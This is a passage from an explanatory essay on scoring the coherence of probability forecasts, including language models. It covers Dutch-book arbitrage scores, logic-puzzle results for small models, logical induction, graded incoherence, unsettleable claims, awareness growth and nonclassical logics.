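| Phi-2 | 0.195 | 1.164 | 42% | 57% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.698 | 1.698 | 79% | 35% |

Qwen2.5-3B has by far the lowest penalty, but it decided only about 15 puzzles. TinyLlama leaned towards "yes" on almost everything. (Some of the figures don't fit together. Qwen2.5-3B's penalty was above zero on 6.4% of puzzles and never more than 0.245, which would make its average at most 0.016.)

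A low total is sometimes correct. In 62 of the puzzles, the premises neither prove nor disprove the claim, so the right answer to both questions is "no" and the total should be close to zero. But Qwen2.5-3B left the claim undecided not only in 97% of these puzzles, but also in 94% of those where the premises prove the claim and 92% of those where they disprove it.

The penalty counts only totals above 100%, which suits these puzzles because both answers can be "no". For an ordinary claim and its negation, a total below 100% also allows a Dutch book. Applying the penalty to such a pair treats the stated numbers as prices at which the forecaster would buy a ticket but need not sell one.

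This choice can reverse a ranking. If the models had given the same answers about ordinary claims and their negations but had been required to both buy and sell at those prices, Qwen2.5-3B's average linear score would have been just over 0.45, the worst of the four models, and TinyLlama's would have been about 0.35.

### A refuser, a hedger and a committer

Suppose three forecasters each receive 100 ordinary claims and their negations, and 85 of the claims turn out to be true. The refuser gives no probabilities. The hedger gives 50% to every claim and every negation. The committer gives every claim 90% and every negation 20%, so each pair adds up to 110% instead of 100%.

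| Scoring rule | Refuser | Hedger | Committer | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for totals above 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | Refuser and hedger tie, committer |
| Linear score, refusal means no trade | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | Refuser and hedger tie, committer |
| Linear score, refusal recorded as 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | Hedger, committer, refuser |
| Logarithmic score, refusal recorded as 0% | Unlimited | 0 | 0.020 | Hedger, committer, refuser |
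| Commitment score (higher is better) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | Committer, hedger, refuser |
| Claims decided (higher is better) | 0% | 0% | 100% | Committer, refuser and hedger tie |
| Brier score | None | 0.25 | 0.13 | Committer, hedger (refuser unranked) |

The forecaster that declines to bet ranks either joint first or last on the linear score, depending only on how the tester records its refusals. If the tester kept asking it until it gave a number, the forecaster could have any rank.

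The committer is the most accurate forecaster and correctly decides 85 of the 100 claims, but the hedger scores better on every measure of coherence. The committer's logarithmic score of 0.020 would fail the Negation check that Paleka and colleagues use.

The commitment score alone doesn't fix this. The committer scores higher than the hedger only because its probabilities add up to more than 100%. A coherent forecaster that gave 90% and 10% would tie with the hedger at 1.00. The share of claims decided is better at distinguishing forecasters that commit from those that hedge. Testers could also publish each model's refusal rate and compare models only on questions they all answered.

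None of these rules rewards a well-judged refusal. To reward one, testers need some questions that a good forecaster should leave unanswered. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on medical questions and found that even highly accurate models often answered when they should have abstained. Giving the models an explicit option to abstain helped much more than using a larger model or more advanced prompts.

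## How coherent can a forecaster with limited computation be?

The rules of probability require a forecaster to be certain of anything that must be true. That is easy for "it will rain tomorrow or it will not", but they also require certainty about mathematical facts that almost nobody has worked out. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from everything, including "1 + 1 = 2". A claim can't be more probable than something it implies, so a coherent forecaster must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the forecaster must give it 0%. A sensible person who hasn't done the calculation would say about 10%.

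An opponent who has calculated the digit can make a sure profit from that person by buying a $1 ticket on 7 for 10 cents if the digit is a 7, and selling one for 10 cents if it isn't. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that the opponent only has to know a logical fact that the bettor doesn't. A sure loss is supposed to count against a person's beliefs if they could have discovered it by reasoning alone. This person could have discovered it by calculating the digit, but perhaps not in the time available.

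### Why checking coherence is hard

Forecasting questions rarely concern π, but a long list of ordinary questions can involve logic that is just as hard. Andrews notes that a computer can find an opponent's best bets by solving a linear program in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of events and outcomes. But there can be far too many outcomes. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock experiment, the four ranges of returns gave 4 outcomes for one day, 16 for two days and 256 for four days, the longest period they tested. Ten days would give more than a million, and sixty yes-or-no votes can turn out in more than a quintillion ways.

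A cleverer method might avoid listing every outcome, but probably not in all cases. Deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, a result that Dragonevskiy takes from work by Georgakopoulos and colleagues in 1988 and Pitowsky in 1991. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes". Here, the proof is a distribution that fits the stated probabilities. For 60 events, it needs at most 61 outcomes, however many are possible.

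An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, such as deciding whether a long list of conditions can all hold at once. A forecaster who gives each condition 100% is coherent exactly when the conditions can all hold at once, so a fast general test of coherence would solve that problem too. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

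This result concerns the worst cases. For 14 events about one day's stock return, the check takes a moment.

### Three officials and a limited opponent

Suppose three officials, Ana, Ben and Cara, each vote yes or no. A forecaster is certain that Ana and Ben will vote differently, that Ben and Cara will, and that Ana and Cara will. Any two of these claims could be true together. For example, if Ana and Cara vote yes and Ben votes no, Ben differs from both. But all three claims can't be true, because there are only two ways to vote, so at least two of the officials must vote the same way.

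For each of the three pairs, an opponent can sell the forecaster a ticket that pays $1 if the pair votes differently. If the forecaster gives each of these outcomes a 100% probability, it will pay $1 per ticket, so the opponent takes in $3.

| Result | Pairs that differ | Opponent pays out | Opponent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three vote the same way | 0 | $0 | $3 |
| Two vote one way, one the other | 2 | $2 | $1 |

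The opponent is guaranteed at least $1 on a total stake of $3, so the linear score is 1/3. The nearest coherent forecast gives each pair a two-thirds chance of differing. But an opponent who could bet on only two of the pairs could not guarantee a profit.

Dragonevskiy uses limits like this to define a ladder of opponents. An opponent on rung k can combine bets on at most k claims, using patterns from a fixed list of logical rules. Rung 2 covers a claim and its negation, for example, and rung 3 covers "A and B" together with A and B. The ladder theorem has three parts:

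- The most an opponent on a given rung can guarantee is the linear score of the worst group of claims it can bet on.
- Moving up a rung never lowers this profit, and at the top it equals the full linear score.
- For any fixed rung, a computer can check for profits in polynomial time, whereas checking for full coherence is NP-complete.

A computer can easily go through the 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three in a set of sixty claims, but the same set contains about 75 billion groups of ten.

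An example with five officials shows how much the lower rungs can achieve. The officials form ten pairs, and the two members of a pair can differ in at most six of them, which happens when the vote splits three to two. The table gives the guaranteed profit per dollar of total stake against a forecaster who gives every pair the same probability of differing.

| Probability for each pair | Up to 2 tickets | Up to 3 tickets | All 10 tickets | Total squared error if the vote is 3–2 |
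|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 4.00 |
| 66.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 2.44 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.40 |

A forecaster that removed only the contradictions among groups of three would move from 100% to 66.7%. It would still be incoherent, but it would have nearly all the accuracy that full coherence brings here. Dragonevskiy proves that partial repairs have the same guarantee as full ones. Moving to the nearest forecast, by squared distance, that passes every check on a rung lowers the total squared error whatever the outcomes.

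Checks that examine only a fixed number of claims at a time can't catch every inconsistency. Suppose 101 officials sit in a circle, each voting yes or no, and a forecaster is certain that each of the 101 pairs of neighbours will vote differently. Any 100 of these claims can be true together, but all 101 can't. An opponent who sells the forecaster equal bets on all 101 claims is guaranteed a profit of at least 1/101 of the total stake, but leaving out even one bet removes that guarantee.

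Dragonevskiy also predicted that training a model against opponents on one rung would not make it more coherent on the next. When the training penalised only contradictions between two claims, a small model's incoherence on "A and B" questions barely changed, as predicted. But in all ten runs of the second training experiment, the model became more coherent about chains of comparisons, such as who is older than whom, although these involve three claims. The improvement seems to depend more on which words appeared in training than on how many claims the pattern involves.

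The number of tickets also does not fully measure difficulty. A bet on the 87,653rd digit of π involves only one claim, but working out which side to take requires a long calculation.

### Being uncertain about logic

Philosophers have tried to relax the requirement of logical omniscience without giving up probability. In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a "slightly more realistic" theory in which people must respect an implication only once they know about it. Under this theory, the forecaster in the officials example would be at fault only after noticing that the three claims conflict.

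Daniel Garber came to the problem in 1983 through a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. When Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the shift, physicists treated this as strong support for the theory. But a logically omniscient scientist would already have known about the orbit and everything the theory implied, so Einstein's result would have taught them nothing. Garber let people be uncertain whether a theory implies a fact, so that discovering the implication can raise their confidence in the theory. Haim Gaifman later suggested judging a person's probabilities against a limited set of sentences and deductions instead of all of logic.

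Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rules until someone finds a proof doesn't tell us what to believe in the meantime. Suppose a program will take years to finish, and we assign a probability of 100% to both "it will output 0" and "it will output 1". We may not be able to work out which claim is false, but we can see immediately that they can't both be true. A good theory should rule out these probabilities now, without requiring us to know the output.

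### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues' own answer, logical induction, limits the opponent's computing time instead of the number of tickets. They imagine a market in mathematical claims that runs forever. Every day, a forecaster posts a price for each claim, at which anyone can buy or sell a share worth $1 if the claim is true. A slow but reliable process publishes more and more theorems. Traders decide what to buy and sell from the history of prices. The time a trader takes to compute its strategy for day n can grow only polynomially with n.

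A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited, considering only outcomes that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears, the trader could lose all the money it has spent. After that, each day's purchase gains 50 cents without risk, so the trader's profit grows without limit.

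A logical inductor is a forecaster whose prices no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be a logical inductor. Each day, the program combines the strategies of a growing list of traders, with a limited budget for each and less weight on those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

Such prices always exist because a trader has to change its orders gradually as prices change. Without this condition, the claim "this claim's price today is below 50 cents" would have no such price. Below 50 cents the claim would be true and traders would buy, and at 50 cents or more it would be false and they would sell. If traders have to move gradually from buying to selling, they pass through a price at which they do neither.

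In the limit, a logical inductor's prices converge to coherent values, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0. The inductor also learns many patterns long before it can prove them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For inputs far enough along, the prices of the three possible outputs will add up to nearly $1, well before anyone can finish running the program on them. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as the digits get more distant.

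The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee sensible prices on any particular day. We could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and the forecaster would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from a finite number of bad days. Any finite record of answers, however contradictory, could therefore be the start of a logical inductor's record, so no test of an actual language model could show that it fails the criterion.

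There is also no general way to calculate how long we would have to wait for good prices. If a program could calculate when the price of any provable claim would come within a given distance of $1, we could use it to find out whether any given claim is provable, and no program can do that. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, calls it a partial solution. The theory shows that limiting the opponent can produce a workable standard for a forecaster that lacks logical omniscience. An arbitrage score only has to measure the contradictions in a finite list of answers.

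### Is it better to be less incoherent?

If full coherence is out of reach, getting closer to it might still be worthwhile. The philosopher Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but a part that is closer to one usually works better. To apply this argument to probabilities, we need to know whether less incoherent forecasts are also better in some way.

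De Bona and the philosopher Julia Staffel show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) that, for suitable pairs of incoherence and inaccuracy measures, some ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. One way is to move straight towards the nearest coherent forecast, even if the forecaster stops partway. If a forecaster gives a claim 90% and its negation 40%, the nearest coherent forecast by squared distance is 75% and 25%.

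| Claim, negation | Total squared error if the claim is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 40% | 0.170 | 1.170 |
| 82.5%, 32.5% (halfway) | 0.136 | 1.136 |
| 75%, 25% (nearest coherent) | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 60%, 40% (also coherent) | 0.320 | 0.720 |

Going halfway lowers the error whether or not the claim is true. But a forecaster that becomes coherent by cutting its forecast from 90% to 60% nearly doubles its error if the claim is true. De Bona and Staffel therefore describe "less incoherent is better" and "more accurate is better" as compatible but not equivalent.

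The guarantee also depends on matching the measure of incoherence to the measure of accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to both a claim and its negation, and 50% to an unrelated question. The linear score measures distance by the largest change to any single probability. By that measure, no coherent forecast is nearer than one that gives 50% to the claim, 50% to its negation and 60% to the unrelated question. But if the answer to the unrelated question turns out to be "no", moving to this forecast raises the total squared error from 0.77 to 0.86. To get the guarantee for squared error, the forecaster has to find the nearest coherent forecast by squared distance. De Bona and Staffel suggest using such mismatches as arguments against some of the measures.

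In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel favoured one Dutch-book measure and a matching distance measure. Her later book, *Unsettled Thoughts*, combines the practical and accuracy arguments. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, summarises her result that any incoherent credences can be moved slightly towards coherence in some way that is certain to make them more accurate and also reduces their exposure to Dutch books. This seems to make the credences better at both representing the world and guiding action, though Konek thinks the argument needs a small change.

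These results show that a good move exists, but finding it can be as hard as checking coherence. For a forecaster with limited time, an hour of research may improve a forecast more than an hour spent reconciling it with other forecasts. Psychologists such as Gerd Gigerenzer have also argued that simple rules of thumb can produce accurate judgements with little effort, even when those judgements sometimes contradict each other.

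### Should a score allow for computation?

Someone who acts on contradictory forecasts loses the same amount however hard the contradiction was to avoid, so the ordinary, unadjusted score is right for them. But a researcher who wants to know how well a model reasons has to distinguish bad reasoning from problems that were too hard for anyone.

Difficulty does little to justify the incoherence in the stock experiment. A model could be coherent by using the same probabilities for four ranges every time and adding them up, which takes more computation than estimating a single event but is still tractable. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to use some of their computation to consider related events before they answer. If a forecaster were asked about every pair among 60 officials, difficulty would be a much better reason for not being fully coherent, but it wouldn't justify contradictory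 forecasts about just three of them.

Reporting the profit separately for pairs of claims, groups of three and the whole set would show this difference. A profit that an opponent can find by checking pairs reflects worse on a forecaster's reasoning than an equal profit that takes a search through billions of combinations, because the forecaster could have avoided it with less computation. When the full search takes too much computation, testers should also state how long the opponent searched. Any sure profit the opponent finds is real, but a larger one may exist, so the result is a lower limit on the full score.

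The forecaster's computation matters just as much. Andrews and Sarkar capped every response at 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) but left the reasoning settings at their defaults, so their ranking describes the models roughly as customers would get them. Suppose the average profit made against one model falls from 0.020 to 0.005 when its limit rises from 500 tokens to 8,000, while the profit against another stays at 0.010. The second model is more coherent at 500 tokens but the first is more coherent at 8,000, and a single score for each would hide this change in ranking.

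A fairer test would run each model with several computation budgets and report the arbitrage profit and accuracy for each. The budget should include hidden reasoning and the computation used to answer any extra questions, such as those ArbitrageForecaster generates. Comparing accuracy at the same budget would show whether a model had become more coherent by reasoning less about the original question.

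## What about claims that are never priced or never settled?

An opponent can bet only on the questions a tester asked, and it has to guarantee a profit over the outcomes the tester listed, no matter how much computation it has. The score therefore doesn't cover claims nobody asked about, claims no event will settle, or possibilities nobody has thought of.

### Claims nobody asked about

Suppose a tester asks only whether the Democrats will win a two-party election, and the forecaster says 60%. The linear score is zero, as it would be for any answer from 0% to 100%, because an opponent can't profit in both outcomes by trading a single ticket. If the tester then asks about the Republicans and gets 60% again, the score rises to 0.10, even though the forecaster may have been ready to give that answer from the start.

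Adding events never lowers the linear score, so the score on a short list is only a lower limit on the score for a longer list that includes it. Andrews and Sarkar note that if the score is zero, the stated prices extend to some probability distribution over every event we can build from the ones tested. Each of those events therefore has at least one safe price.

De Finetti showed that the safe prices for an unpriced claim form a range, from the lowest to the highest probability the claim could have under any distribution that fits the stated prices. Suppose a forecaster gives one bill a 70% chance of passing and another 60%, and nobody asks whether both will pass. The two probabilities add up to 130%, so the chance that both pass must be at least 30%. It also can't exceed the second bill's 60%, so the safe range is 30% to 60%.

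If the forecaster later says 20%, the opponent buys the "both" ticket for 20 cents, sells the two single tickets for a total of $1.30, and is $1.10 ahead before the votes.

| Bills that pass | Opponent collects | Opponent pays out | Opponent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1 | $2 | $0.10 |
| One | $0 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $1.10 |

The sure profit is 10 cents on three tickets, a linear score of about 0.033.

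For most other claims, the stated prices constrain the probability very little. The chance that at least one bill passes could be anything from 70% to 100%, and the chance of rain in Lisbon could be anything from 0% to 100%. A forecaster with a perfect consistency score on the bills could still give a 90% chance of rain and a 90% chance of no rain.

### Who chooses the questions?

Whoever writes the list can therefore affect which model looks best. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and two models give these probabilities:

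| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate wins | 40%, 40%, 40% | 30%, 30%, 40% |
| Each candidate loses | 60%, 60%, 60% | 75%, 75%, 65% |
| Average score on the three win–lose pairs | 0 | 0.025 |
| Score on the three "wins" questions | 0.067 | 0 |
| Score on all six questions | 0.067 | 0.050 |

A tester who checks only negation will prefer X, and one who asks only who will win will prefer Y. Asking all six questions favours Y, but a different six might not. How closely the questions are linked matters as well as how many there are. In the stock experiment, Andrews and Sarkar's linked sets produced higher profits than dispersed sets of the same size.

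Paleka and colleagues kept only the most relevant combinations of questions, to avoid oddities such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. This makes the test more like ordinary forecasting, but it also removes pairs of subjects that a model has probably never seen together, and a model might contradict itself more on those pairs. GPT-4o wrote and vetted many of the questions and was also one of the models tested. It had an advantage if models handle their own phrasing better than other models' phrasing.

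Paleka and colleagues suggest training a forecaster against an adversary that picks the checks it predicts the forecaster will fail. This would make it harder for a model to learn to pass a fixed set of checks without forecasting any better. But each model would face different questions, which would make models harder to compare. Testers could avoid this by pooling the questions the adversary found for each model and giving every model the whole pool.

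### Bets that never pay out

One exception would refute the claim that every electron has the same charge, but no number of measurements could prove it. A ticket that pays $1 if someone proves the claim will therefore never pay, and a $1 ticket on its negation will pay only if someone finds an exception. A physicist who is 90% sure of the claim and thinks there is a 2% chance that anyone will ever find an exception should value the first ticket at nothing and the second at 2 cents. Read as probabilities, those prices have a linear score of 0.49, almost the worst possible, even though the physicist's credences of 90% in the claim and 10% in its negation are coherent.

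Counterfactual claims have a similar problem. Nobody can observe what unemployment would have been if the US government had not rescued the banks in 2008. People disagree about whether anything could settle moral claims, such as the claim that eating meat is wrong. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) adds everyday cases, including the effects of a policy and whether a social media post counts as misinformation.

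We can still apply the betting argument to claims that are never settled by imagining a judge who knows the truth and settles the bets. An opponent would make the usual 20 cents from a forecaster who gave 60% to both the electron claim and its negation, whatever the judge announced, so we can calculate the profit without a judge.

But supposing that an all-knowing judge settles a bet can change what the bet is worth. A person might be fairly confident that no being knows everything, yet a ticket on that claim would be worthless because the judge's existence would make the claim false. And if there are no moral facts, the judge might have nothing to announce about whether eating meat is wrong.

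Testers could instead ask a proxy question that will resolve, such as whether most physicists in a 2050 survey will accept the law. The bet then has a clear payoff, but it is about a different claim. Someone can consistently give the law 90% and the survey result 60%, so testing the proxy doesn't test their opinion of the law. A proxy can even lead to the wrong conclusion. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, traders bet on mortality with and without a health programme. The prices might imply higher mortality with the programme even if it saves lives, because governments may adopt it only when mortality is already high.

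The accuracy argument avoids both payoffs and the complications of the judge. Moving from 60% for each claim to 50% for each lowers the total squared error whether or not the law is true, and whether or not anyone ever finds out. But the argument still assumes that exactly one of the two claims is true. If moral claims are neither true nor false, a credence in one can't be accurate or inaccurate.

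### Paying by the last forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a way to pay people for forecasts on questions that nobody can settle. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid based on how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the final forecast in place of the truth.

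If the previous forecast was p, yours is q and the final one is r, your payment is

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A forecaster who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% gains about 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses about 0.17 if it is 40%.

The final forecaster has seen your forecast and many later ones. If everyone is honest, your best estimate of the final forecast is your own probability, so you do best to report it. Someone near the end could gain by exaggerating, because the final forecaster might believe them, and forecasts that agree earn more when they are confident. Srinivasan and colleagues use the flat fee to remove that incentive.

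Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that the forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same known probabilities, and have information that is independent once the truth is known. There are other equilibria, including one where everybody repeats the same number and earns nothing, and one where everybody swaps "yes" and "no". They had not tried the market in practice, and called such tests the most important next step.

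*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) says "market" is the wrong word for this design, which compares forecasters with their peers. It is more critical of ordinary markets that settle at their own final price, describing them as bubbles without a fundamental value. Researchers once settled a market on the replication of scientific studies at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. Those prices correctly predicted 75% of the results, but that isn't evidence for the method, because the traders had expected the market to settle normally.

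A self-resolving market would not change the arbitrage score. If the market's final forecast is r, a ticket on the claim pays r and a ticket on its negation pays 1 − r, so an opponent who sells both to the 60/60 forecaster still takes in $1.20 and pays out $1. In general, a coherent final forecast is a weighted average of the possible outcomes, so a profit guaranteed in every outcome is also guaranteed at the final forecast. The market does give forecasters a reason to report what they know, which an arbitrage score doesn't. It would probably work badly if the traders were copies of one language model, since they learned from the same text and have little independent information.

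### Events years away

Paleka and colleagues built their 2028 benchmark from questions that will resolve too late to help anyone choose a model today. They gave a language model six example questions and some topic tags, such as "Brazil" and "NBA", and had it write new question titles. They removed near-duplicates, then had GPT-4o write the details and resolution dates and filter out unclear questions. They used 900 of the resulting questions to make 3,000 groups for their ten consistency checks.

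"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" hypothesises that consistency will also correlate with accuracy over long periods. Its evidence comes from questions that resolved within a few months, so researchers can't test this properly until the questions in its benchmark resolve. Some may resolve before 2028, and a newer model could then look consistent because its training data included the answers.

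Andrews and Sarkar asked about stock returns on a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, provided the company's shares were still trading.

| Date of the return | Average guaranteed profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Next trading day | 0.0021 | 0.0015 to 0.0027 |
| 2 years ahead | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
| 5 years ahead | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| 10 years ahead | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

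The long-range profits are three to four times the next-day profit, but distance in time alone is a poor explanation. The profit did not grow between two years and ten, and a forecaster that knows nothing about a day in 2035 can still be coherent by using the same four probabilities for every question. The long-range prompts were also more complicated, which may have contributed, since the model's coherence was sensitive to wording in the other experiments.

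Anyone can calculate these profits before a question resolves, but the delay would matter to a real bettor. Suppose a question resolves in ten years. If a forecaster gives 60% to each side, an opponent can sell it a $1 ticket on each, collect $1.20 now and pay out $1 later. If the forecaster gives 40% to each side, the opponent has to buy both tickets for 80 cents now to collect $1 in ten years. The opponent would do better to put the 80 cents in a bank at 3% interest, where it would grow to about $1.08. If the question never resolves, the opponent keeps the whole $1.20 in the first case and loses the 80 cents in the second.

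Both forecasters have a linear score of 0.10, so for distant or unsettleable claims the linear score is a poor estimate of betting losses. It still measures the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, and the logarithmic score still measures a guaranteed improvement in accuracy, provided that one of the listed outcomes is true. Contradictions about distant events can also cost money long before the events happen, because a company that plans for 2035 using two incompatible forecasts is spending money on those plans today.

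### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people thought importing coal was a viable alternative. The effect on the climate was a good reason to choose hydropower but played no part in the decision. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use this as an example of limited awareness, the inability to take a relevant possibility into account. Awareness can grow by refinement, when someone divides a possibility they already had in mind, or by expansion, when they add a new one.

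In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks their friend Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, with a one-third chance of each. Then they realise that Jan could be a leftist. At the old prices, three tickets that each pay $1 if Jan holds one of the original three views cost $1 in total. Together they pay $1 if Jan holds any of those views and nothing if she is a leftist, so the person can lose money by buying all three but can't gain any.

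An arbitrage score doesn't detect this fault. The loss isn't certain, and the old prices fit a distribution that gives "leftist" no chance, so the linear score is still zero. If the person now gives "leftist" 10% without changing the other prices, the total is 110% and the score rises to 0.025. They could fix this by lowering each of the three old probabilities to 30%, or by taking all 10 points from "liberal". Both fixes make the prices coherent, so the score can't be used to choose between them.

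The best-known rule for making this choice is Reverse Bayesianism, named by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. It requires people to keep the ratios between their old probabilities, which gives 30% each here. Steele and Stefánsson think the rule fails when the new possibility bears on the old ones. Suppose you thought your partner was working late, but you see them enter your best friend's house and conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. It is reasonable to now think an affair less likely than before, relative to an innocent friendship, but the rule forbids this change.

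Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two cases with the same structure but different sensible answers. In one, you hear singing in the shower of a flat and think it must be the landlord or his tenant Bob. Then you realise there may be another tenant. In the other, you expect a coin to land either heads or tails and think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. With made-up numbers for the new possibilities, the changes might look like this:

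| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 50%, Bob 50% | Landlord 40%, Bob 40%, another tenant 20% |
| Coin | Heads 50%, lion 50% | Heads 50%, lion 40%, Stonehenge 10% |

The landlord becomes less likely, but heads does not. The starting probabilities follow the same pattern in both cases, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give both answers. Mahtani suggests that people already have attitudes to claims they have never consciously considered, such as a disposition to accept certain bets if offered. This fits language models fairly well, since a model will give a probability for almost any claim when asked.

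Others would keep more of the standard theory. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by separating the change in what a person is aware of from the later step of assigning probabilities. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can already handle these cases if we treat all growth in awareness as refinement, or learning to make finer distinctions.

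Betting and accuracy arguments don't settle the dispute. Pettigrew takes six arguments for the standard rule for updating on evidence, half of them practical and half about accuracy, and applies them to growing awareness, where the arguments give different results. Some impose no constraint. Others require only that your present probabilities be a weighted average of the ones you might move to. The strictest require you to keep your old probabilities when you refine a possibility, which Pettigrew finds implausible. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

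Steele and Stefánsson do find a role for Dutch books when people expect to become aware of new possibilities. Suppose you give "sunny" 40%, "cloudy" 40% and "some other weather" 20%, but are sure you will raise the last figure to 30% once you think of what the other weather could be. A bookie can buy a ticket from you today for 20 cents that pays $1 if there is some other weather, then sell it back to you later for 30, so you lose 10 cents whatever the weather. Steele and Stefánsson extend the argument to cases where you are unsure how your probability will change. A score based on one set of answers can't detect this kind of inconsistency, but testers could look for something similar by asking a model about "some other party" before and after naming the smaller parties.

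The tester can also overlook possible outcomes. A tester who thinks Jan must be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative will penalise a forecaster who leaves 10% for anything else, just as the tester in the election example did after overlooking a third candidate. Adding "none of these" to the outcome set removes the penalty.

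## Which logic and which rules of probability does a score assume?

A tester can change a forecaster's score by adding "none of these" to the list of possible outcomes, even if the forecaster's answers stay the same. The list also determines which logic the forecaster has to follow. The linear program that finds the opponent's best bets uses only a table of which tickets pay in which outcomes, with no separate rule about negation. The probabilities of a claim and its negation have to add up to 100% only because exactly one of the two tickets pays in every outcome the tester listed.

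### Two tickets that might both fail

If a forecaster gives 40% to a claim and 40% to its negation, a $1 ticket on each costs 40 cents. When exactly one of the tickets must pay, the linear score is 0.10. But if a ticket pays only when someone establishes the claim on it, possibly neither will ever pay. An opponent who bought both could then lose the whole 80 cents, so the score is zero.

The same change cuts the score for the physicist's prices on the electron claim and its negation from 0.49 to zero.

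Followers of intuitionistic logic understand a true claim roughly as one that somebody could prove, so they don't accept that every claim is either true or false. In 2003 the philosopher Brian Weatherson gave a Dutch book argument for probabilities that follow this logic, based on people settling bets only when they know the result. Under his rules, the probabilities of a claim and its negation can add up to less than 100% but never to more. Mohammad and Hasan's penalty for logic puzzles, which applies only to totals above 100%, is exactly twice the linear score for this outcome set.

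The issue can also arise in ordinary forecasting questions. One example from Paleka and colleagues asks whether Russia will send people to the Moon before 2030, and resolves to "No" if there is no clear public information. If a tester wrote the opposite question with the same default, both could resolve to "No", so a forecaster might sensibly give each a 40% chance of "Yes". For the two to be opposites, the second question needs to default to "Yes".

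### Weighted averages of the permitted outcomes

Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, discusses a patch of colour on the border between red and orange. Many people think there is no fact about whether the patch is red, so they doubt that it must be either red or not red. The standard rules of probability require them to be certain that it is one or the other. Williams thinks people who reject a logic would be mad to accept rules of belief based on it.

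Before betting on the patch, people must decide what a ticket on "it is red" pays if the patch is a borderline case. Bradley (2017), in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, approaches this by asking how strongly a perfectly rational and fully informed person would believe the claim. The answer could be 0, one half or 1. Once we choose an answer, each possible outcome becomes a list of payouts, which may include amounts between $0 and $1.

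De Finetti's theorem then takes a more general form, in which prices are safe from a Dutch book exactly when they are a weighted average of the permitted lists of payouts, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Paris (2001) gave a general proof in *A note on the Dutch Book method* and applied it to several logics, including intuitionistic logic and paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other claim. The ordinary arguments for both directions of the theorem still work, because neither relies on the payouts being 0 or 1.

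Here are four ways to treat a claim that is neither plainly true nor plainly false. The outcome set for each also includes the two ordinary outcomes, in which one ticket pays $1 and the other pays nothing.

| Treatment of the extra case | Coherent totals for claim and negation | Linear score of 40%, 40% | Linear score of 60%, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't happen | Exactly 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
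| Neither ticket pays | 100% or less | 0 | 0.10 |
| Each ticket pays 50 cents | Exactly 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both tickets pay $1 | 100% or more | 0.10 | 0 |

The last row suits philosophers who think some contradictions are true. Their usual example is "this sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true.

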